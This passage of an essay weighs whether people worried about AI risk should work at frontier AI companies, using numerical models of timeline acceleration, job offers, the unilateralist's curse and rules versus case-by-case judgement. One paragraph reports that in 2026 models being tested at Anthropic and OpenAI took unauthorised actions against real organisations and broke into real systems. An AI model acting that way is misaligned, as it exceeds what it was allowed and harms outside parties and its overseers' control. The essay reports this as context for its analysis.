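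Another critic guessed in 2023 that competition from Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. A defender of the careful-company strategy answered that an early product release doesn't bring advanced AI forward by the same number of months. If the critic is right and each lost year adds 5 percentage points of risk, the lost months add about 1.3 to 2.1 points. To offset that with *D* at 10 points, Anthropic would have to raise the chance that a careful company reaches advanced AI first by roughly 13 to 21 percentage points. With *D* at 2 points, it would have to raise that chance by at least 62 points. The case for Anthropic therefore depends mainly on whether it behaves much more safely than its rivals.

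### How the careful companies behaved

According to a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid intensifying the race. By late 2025, Carlsmith thought a commitment not to push the frontier would conflict with what Anthropic was doing. He believed the earlier reluctance had been sincere, because the company had made sacrifices to hold back, and he distinguished abandoning a sincere intention from breaking a promise. That distinction matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's restraint.

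The scaling policy had also changed. Critics said that Anthropic had trained models before defining certain early-warning tests required for them, and that it had narrowed its protections against theft to exclude theft by employees with access to the models. Carlsmith hadn't studied these changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable, but he still took them as a sign of how little anyone can rely on a voluntary policy under intense competition. The policy may soon face a harder test, since Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to reach the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

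In summer 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models they were testing had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated. She attributes the pauses partly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. This is some of the best evidence that worried staff can affect what companies do. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pauses show that a company can stop some work for a few weeks after an accident, but they are weak evidence that it would give up its lead to prevent one.

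Anthropic has since gone further than its critics might have expected, by letting METR examine internal evidence and by promising to wait 14 days before using new frontier models in its own research. These steps suggest that *D* is above zero, but it may not be large, because Anthropic's models also broke into real systems in the incidents.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He said staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, he said, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

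Two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

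Hubinger and Coxon barely disagree about the danger, but they made different choices about whether to stay. Learning more about AI risk therefore won't help a job applicant decide which of them to follow. The best choice may depend on the job. Coxon worked on training models and Hubinger works on alignment, so an argument that Coxon should have left earlier isn't necessarily an argument against Hubinger's job.

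### One job offer

Carlsmith described his own decision in detail when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because it seemed to him that the AI industry would be worse without the company. He added that a fair comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

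Carlsmith didn't think the question about Anthropic was decisive, since a person can do good work at a harmful organisation. He was more worried that another job would be better. He also acknowledged that the worst dangers might come from models that disobey such a document, in which case improving its wording would help little. One reader thought the post read like a full justification for turning the job down. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently.

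A numerical example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose an engineer has two offers, one to do alignment research at a frontier company and one from a nonprofit that tests models. If 1,000 people do equally useful safety work, each moves the field forward by about nine hours a year. She thinks she would move it forward by 18 hours a year at the company, with the help of its models, and by 11 at the nonprofit.

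If she worked directly on scaling models, each year of her work would shorten the timeline by two hours. A year of her alignment work would shorten it by a tenth as much, or 12 minutes, and a year at the nonprofit would shorten it by two minutes. Suppose also that shortening the timeline by an hour does as much harm as 30 hours of safety progress does good, the ratio used earlier for 2026.

| Job | Safety progress per year | Time taken off the timeline | Harm, in hours of safety progress | Net effect |
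|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research at the company | 18 hours | 12 minutes | 6 hours | +12 hours |
| Testing models at the nonprofit | 11 hours | 2 minutes | 1 hour | +10 hours |
| Scaling models at the company | none | 2 hours | 60 hours | −60 hours |

The company job is slightly better, but only if she gets the access she expects. If she achieved 13 hours of safety progress there instead of 18, the nonprofit would be better. The nonprofit would also be better if the company moved her to scaling work for just 3% of her time, or about seven working days a year. At 17%, or two months a year, her company job would do more harm than good. If an hour lost is worth only ten hours of safety progress, these limits rise to 15% and 44%.

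To justify the scaling job by her influence on colleagues, she would have to do as much for safety in her spare time as nearly seven full-time safety researchers, or a little over two at the lower ratio. This is much harder than the experts' remarks about small marginal effects suggest, because one person's effect on safety is usually small too.

She might instead take the scaling job for two years to learn skills. If this doubled her later safety work from nine hours a year to 18, she would need more than 13 years to make up for the 120 hours of harm, or about four and a half at the lower ratio. A beginner who took half an hour a year off the timeline would need a little over three years, or about one at the lower ratio, though even three years may be too long on the shortest forecasts. This explains some of the disagreement among the experts, since advice that suits a graduate can be wrong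 for a leading engineer.

The estimates leave out how one more recruit would affect each organisation she could join. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and leave other organisations short of staff. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes struggle to match the companies' pay, so an extra applicant may be more valuable to the institutes.

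Because the result depends heavily on the work she ends up doing, she should decide before she starts what would make her leave. She could track how much time she spends on capabilities work, ask for a different role if it passes 3%, and resign, even without another offer, if it stays above 17%. She could also decide to leave if her company weakens a safety commitment just as the commitment is about to slow it down. Carlsmith negotiated one of his conditions in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he finds that he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

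Money can make such conditions hard to keep. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should, because the companies pay well and reward them for staying. It advises people to keep enough savings to quit, and enough friends outside the company to notice when their views are changing. Carlsmith plans to live so that he could afford to leave even if his Anthropic shares lost their value.

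## Is a fixed rule better than weighing each case?

The engineer with two job offers relied on several guesses, and a mistake about any of them could have reversed her answer. A fixed rule might be better for people who expect to make such mistakes often. They could refuse all work that brings advanced AI sooner, or they could stop thinking about timelines altogether. 307th recommends the second rule to most people, but Byrnes would follow neither.

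### How good does judgement have to be?

Suppose a researcher considers ten projects, each of which would help safety somewhat but also speed up AI development. Two have a net value of +5 points each, and the other eight have a net value of −3 each. If her rule is never to accelerate AI, she turns down all ten and scores 0. If her rule is to ignore timelines, she accepts all ten for their safety benefits and scores −14.

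Now suppose she judges each project separately and has the same chance *p* of being right about a good one as about a bad one. On average she scores

2 × 5 × *p* − 8 × 3 × (1 − *p*) = 34*p* − 24.

Weighing each case is better than refusing everything only if *p*, the share of cases she judges correctly, is above about 0.71. At 80% she gains 3.2 points, but at 65% she loses 1.9. This threshold depends on how many of the ten projects are good.

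| Good projects out of ten | Refuse all | Accept all | Accuracy needed to beat both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −22 | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | −14 | 71% |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | 53% |
| 6 | 0 | +18 | 71% |
| 8 | 0 | +34 | 87% |

Judging each case works best when good and bad projects are fairly evenly mixed. If nearly all are bad, or nearly all good, even a careful judge can do worse than someone who follows a simple rule. This is a reason for different rules for different kinds of work. On the three-factor estimate, the side effects of safety research cancel only 1–10% of its benefit, so most ordinary safety projects are probably worth doing. The engineer's scaling job, by contrast, did far more harm than good. Case-by-case judgement is most useful for work between these extremes, such as tools that automate experiments.

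A rare, large effect can also strengthen or weaken the case for refusing everything. If one of the eight bad projects is worth −30 instead of −3, the researcher needs to be right 84% of the time to beat refusing everything. If one of the two good projects is worth +50 instead of +5, refusing everything gives up 55 points, while accepting everything scores +31.

Researchers can't look up their own *p* or learn it from experience, because someone who brings AI forward by a day never finds out, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, Byrnes called his own weighing "super annoying and stressful" but "far superior to blanket policies". But without feedback, he can't show that his accuracy is high enough.

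Two people could partly test their accuracy by judging the same projects separately. If both are right 71% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 59% of the projects. If they agree much less often, at least one of them is probably not accurate enough. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because they may be making the same mistakes.

### Conjecture's higher bar

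*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives reasons to expect mistakes in one direction. Its writers, from Conjecture, compare accelerating AI to stealing, which most people think is occasionally necessary but only with a very good justification. They don't propose an absolute ban, but they require more than a convincing argument for advancing capabilities and write that "the case should be overwhelming".

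Conjecture's writers think money and prestige distort the search for arguments. Investors, journals and the public reward capabilities work much more than alignment work, so people put more effort into arguing that capabilities work is necessary, and they will find such arguments before anyone finds the counterarguments, whether or not the arguments are good. The writers add that one group can advance AI without asking anyone else, and that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher excused their own.

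Shah disputed the point about incentives, because the rewards that Conjecture described had hardly affected him in his work at DeepMind or at a university centre. He expected many alignment researchers to feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger, and to have friends who respect safety work more than capabilities work. He also thought that hardly anyone had tried to persuade safety researchers to advance capabilities. But another participant found that capabilities work attracted funding and status more easily, and had to resist wishful thinking because they badly wanted the risk to be low.

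Both accounts can be accurate, since people in different workplaces face different incentives. An academic in a safety group may lose friends by joining a team that scales up models. An employee with valuable shares in an AI company has a financial reason to believe its work is harmless. People need to ask which way their own situation biases them before they correct for it.

A higher bar can correct for random errors as well as for bias. Suppose the researcher's estimates for the original ten projects have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points. If she accepts every project that looks better than 0, she gains 0.6 points on average. If she accepts only those that look better than +5, she turns down half of the good projects but also 91% of the bad ones, and gains 2.8 points. If wishful thinking also added 3 points to every estimate, she would lose 2.9 points with the bar at 0,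 and she would have to raise her bar by another 3 points to cancel this bias.

But a bar can be too high. If she demands an estimate above +15, she turns down 95% of the good projects and gains 0.4 points, less than she would gain with no extra caution. Conjecture's argument supports some extra caution when most options are bad. It doesn't show that the case for a project must be overwhelming, a requirement that could in practice be almost the same as a ban.

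### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also do too much harm when none of its members is biased, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any one person can act for the whole group, the most optimistic member decides what happens, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one member who is badly mistaken.

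Suppose five safety teams independently discover a cheaper way to train models. Publishing it would do 1 point of harm on balance, and each team's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each team then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one team publishes is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

With ten teams it is 82%. Each team cares only about the common good, and their estimates are right on average.

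The authors give a historical example of reasoning that resembles the arguments for racing to build AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues, which by the authors' account set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

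Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The teams could share their evidence, although this may be impossible if the evidence is itself the dangerous information. They could each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In a model where the true value of an action varies as much as people's errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two people and 1 standard deviation above zero for four. Or the teams could give up the right to decide alone. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would reduce the chance of harmful publication from 58% to 16%, because only one person's error would matter. A majority vote among the five would reduce it to about 3%. Where no vote is possible, each team could try to predict how the others would vote.

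A team can also learn from the others' silence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a team's choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. Suppose there are three teams, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly, and publication is initially as likely to be good as bad. One team thinks publication would be good. If the other two are silent because they judged it harmful, two opinions out of three are against it, and the chance that it would be good falls from 75% to 25%. But if the others would have kept quiet whatever they thought, their silence is not evidence, and the chance stays at 75%.

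The post shows that rational teams can deal with this by only sometimes publishing when their impression is favourable. If 15 people are each right 75% of the time and consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a beneficial one, each should publish on about 15% of favourable impressions. A harmful paper would then appear about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acted on their own impression. With a majority vote, it would appear less than 2% of the time. People who can safely consult each other should therefore do so, even if they reason well alone.

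The curse works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a useful safety tool needs approval from all five reviewers, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Each reviewer should be more willing to approve it than they would be based on their own estimate alone.

### Is acting alone usually harmful?

History doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty to friends, punishment and the urge to conform already deter people from acting alone, so a rule against it would mainly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials able to leak them. But they suggest that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their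 failures.

A commenter on the critical post proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. People who form their own opinions give the group more independent evidence, and the group can still make the important decisions together.

Armstrong (2016) adds in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often catches mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will check for them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. A published training method fits his description well, because even if later testing reveals a problem, nobody can withdraw the method from people who have read it.

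### When is one person's choice a policy?

The unilateralist's curse applies when several people could each take an action and one of them is enough to make it happen. If only one team has the training method, the curse doesn't apply, because no other team could publish it. The curse also applies less to jobs, because each new employee adds only a little to what the company can do. It is therefore a stronger reason for caution about publishing a secret than about joining a company that already employs thousands.

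Conjecture's point about small accelerations adding up applies to jobs too, but the benefits also add up. In the job example, a year of alignment research at the company produced 18 hours of safety progress and shortened the timeline by 12 minutes, which did harm equal to 6 hours of that progress. A thousand such researchers would shorten the timeline by more than eight days a year, but their work would still do three times as much good as harm. Adding up their effects doesn't make a good choice bad, though it is useful for anyone who ignores their own 12 minutes while counting their 18 hours in full.

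A fixed rule can do better than weighing each case if each person's effect depends on how many others make the same choice. Suppose so many alignment researchers join the company that each achieves only 5 hours of safety progress while still doing 6 hours' worth of harm. Then some of them should have gone elsewhere, even though the first few did a lot of good. An applicant who can see how crowded the team is can estimate what one more person would add. But if hundreds of applicants are deciding at the same time after reading the same advice, she can't treat their choices as settled, so she should ask how many of them ought to join.

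A person should therefore treat a choice as a policy when others in the same position will probably reason the same way, and when either one person acting is enough to produce the result or the effect of each person's action depends on how many act. Careers advisers should do the same because their advice reaches many readers, and so should laboratory directors when they write rules for staff. In these cases a mistaken argument does more damage than usual, because everyone who accepts it makes the same mistake and the errors don't cancel out.

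### The duty to do no harm

Some people are reluctant to accelerate AI as a matter of principle rather than calculation. Byrnes suggested that they may be following something like medicine's "first, do no harm", which he neither endorsed nor rejected. According to 80,000 Hours, some people think it is never acceptable to contribute to AI progress while nobody has a plan to make it safe.

A moderate version of this duty gives extra weight to harm that a person causes. If that weight is *k*, the person should act only when

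*B* > *k* × *h*Δ*t*.

The alignment researcher in the example does three times as much good as harm, so she can take the job as long as *k* is below 3. An absolute duty amounts to an infinite *k*, so any acceleration rules out a job, however much good she would do there.

Almost everyone who uses AI would break an absolute rule against shortening timelines. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's shortform*, gives the example of safety researchers who pay for ChatGPT, which brings OpenAI a negligible amount of money. One commenter joked that worried people would have to leave the global economy and live as hermits. In the discussion of Conjecture's post, a reply that appears to be Shah's called it "extremely weird" to refuse anything with a bad effect regardless of its good effects. The person he was answering said they hadn't meant anything so strong.

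Byrnes also mentioned that someone who builds AGI on weekdays and campaigns against it on weekends can look hypocritical. Their position may still be consistent. They can want a law that stops everyone while believing that their own resignation would achieve little, just as someone can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But if the public stops listening to them because of this apparent hypocrisy, their campaigning will do less good than they hoped. They should count that loss when deciding whether to keep the job.

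### Do people worry too much about timelines?

In the comments under *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, 307th argued that worried people exaggerate the harm for psychological reasons. One is loss aversion, which makes people more afraid of increasing the risk than pleased to reduce it. 307th also blamed status quo bias, because people feel much more responsible for the results of joining an AI company than for the results of staying away, even if staying away leaves the company with fewer staff who care about safety.

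Fear may distort estimates as well. Most effects on AI risk are indirect, and 307th thought frightened people believe in harmful effects more readily than helpful ones. For example, they accept that a capabilities paper might hasten a catastrophe, but doubt that the public takes the risk more seriously when respected AI researchers worry about it. Both effects are uncertain and depend on how other people react.

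307th claimed, from personal observation rather than measurements, that people who attack the AI companies admit under pressure that those companies may be reducing the risk. Byrnes replied that many critics are instead very confident the world would be better off if nobody had founded OpenAI. These critics may be wrong, but they reached their view by judging the companies' effects, so loss aversion alone doesn't explain it.

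Even if fear distorts estimates, it doesn't always make decisions worse. Suppose fear lowers each of the researcher's ten noisy estimates by 3 points. If eight of the projects are bad, her average gain rises from 0.6 to 2.5 points because she accepts fewer bad ones, but if eight are good, it falls from 30 to 24. 307th's complaint is therefore more persuasive for safety research, where most projects are probably worth doing, than for work on scaling up models.

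307th also warned of paralysis, since people can describe almost any activity connected with AI as shortening timelines. One commenter expected this danger to grow as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. A rule against all acceleration would then exclude more jobs, and weighing each case would require more estimates.

### When does it make sense to ignore a real cost?

A person doesn't always need to estimate the size of a harm, even if they accept that it's real. Economists measure the value of information by how much better a person's decisions would be, on average, if they had it, so information that couldn't change a decision has no value for that decision. If a project would produce 18 hours of safety progress and do at most 10 hours' worth of harm, the researcher should accept it without working out whether the harm is 2 hours or 9, and can spend the time on the project instead.

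An estimate is more useful when the answer is in doubt. Suppose a researcher is considering a project that has a 70% chance of being worth +4 points and a 30% chance of being worth −6. If she accepts it without investigating, she gains 1 point on average. If she could find out for certain whether the project was good or bad, she would accept it only if it was good and gain 2.8 points on average. Certainty would therefore be worth 1.8 points, and she shouldn't give up more than that to get it.

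A poor estimate can make things worse. If she follows an estimate that is right with probability *p*, she gets

0.7 × 4 × *p* − 0.3 × 6 × (1 − *p*) = 4.6*p* − 1.8

points on average. This is less than 1 if the estimate is right less than about 61% of the time, so she would have done better to accept the project without looking. A perfectly rational person wouldn't have this problem, because they would give a weak estimate little weight. Real people may give a frightening number more weight than it deserves. To justify ignoring timelines, 307th needs to show both that people's estimates are poor and that people can't discount them properly.

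To avoid overlooking a massive acceleration, which is Byrnes's worry, people can spend a few minutes asking how much the work could plausibly shorten timelines and whether that would change their mind. They don't need a full estimate every time. This quick check is probably enough for a student analysing an old model, but someone who has found a much cheaper way to train new ones needs to look further. So people can reasonably ignore timelines within a kind of work they have already checked, but not in every decision.

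### Using rules and judgement together

The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), combined rules with judgement by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, because they usually lack the time and information to work everything out and tend to reason in their own favour. At the critical level, they ask which principles would have the best results if people generally accepted them. They also use this level when principles conflict or a case is very unusual.

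Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about every decision. In the example of the ten projects, the archangel has a *p* of 1 and scores the full 10 points. Ordinary people have to decide when their own judgement is good enough to overrule a principle.

80,000 Hours recommends a rule that suits the intuitive level, which is that people should avoid work where "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI" while nobody knows how to build such AI safely. It calls this rule of thumb pretty reasonable but not always decisive, because some work may reduce risk more than it increases it. The rule is easy to use because people can often tell what a job is mainly for without estimating how many days or hours it would take off timelines. It excludes most work on scaling up models and allows most security work. It is less helpful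 for someone building a coding agent that could speed up safety and capabilities research equally.

The other positions differ mainly in how often they call for critical thinking. Conjecture's writers want a strong presumption against acceleration, with very few exceptions. 307th wants people to leave timelines out of their everyday decisions, but uses critical thinking to defend that rule, weighing the downsides of withdrawal against what it achieves. Byrnes comes closest to thinking critically every time, but he too has a standing habit of not publishing ideas that others will need to discover on the way to AGI.

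People can also accept a rule against acting alone for different reasons. Bostrom and colleagues note that a rule consequentialist, who thinks an act is right if it follows the best set of rules, can treat such a rule as a genuine moral principle. Others can treat it as a guide to getting the best results. If breaking the rule would clearly do more good, someone who uses it as a guide has a reason to make an exception, while the rule consequentialist can make one only if the best rules allow it.

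On Hare's view, people should reconsider a rule when the facts behind it change. For example, a rule that treated coding tools as harmless applications may have been sensible before AI agents began doing AI research. An unusually attractive job offer is a bad reason to reconsider, because that is when people are most tempted to reason in their own favour.

Someone who wants to make an exception can ask others to help judge it. Suppose three colleagues are each right 65% of the time about the original ten projects. Any one of them deciding alone would lose 1.9 points on average. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the three is right about 72% of the time, which is just enough to come out ahead, by 0.4 points. They should write down their answers before discussing them, so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others, and at least one of them should have nothing to gain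 from the project.
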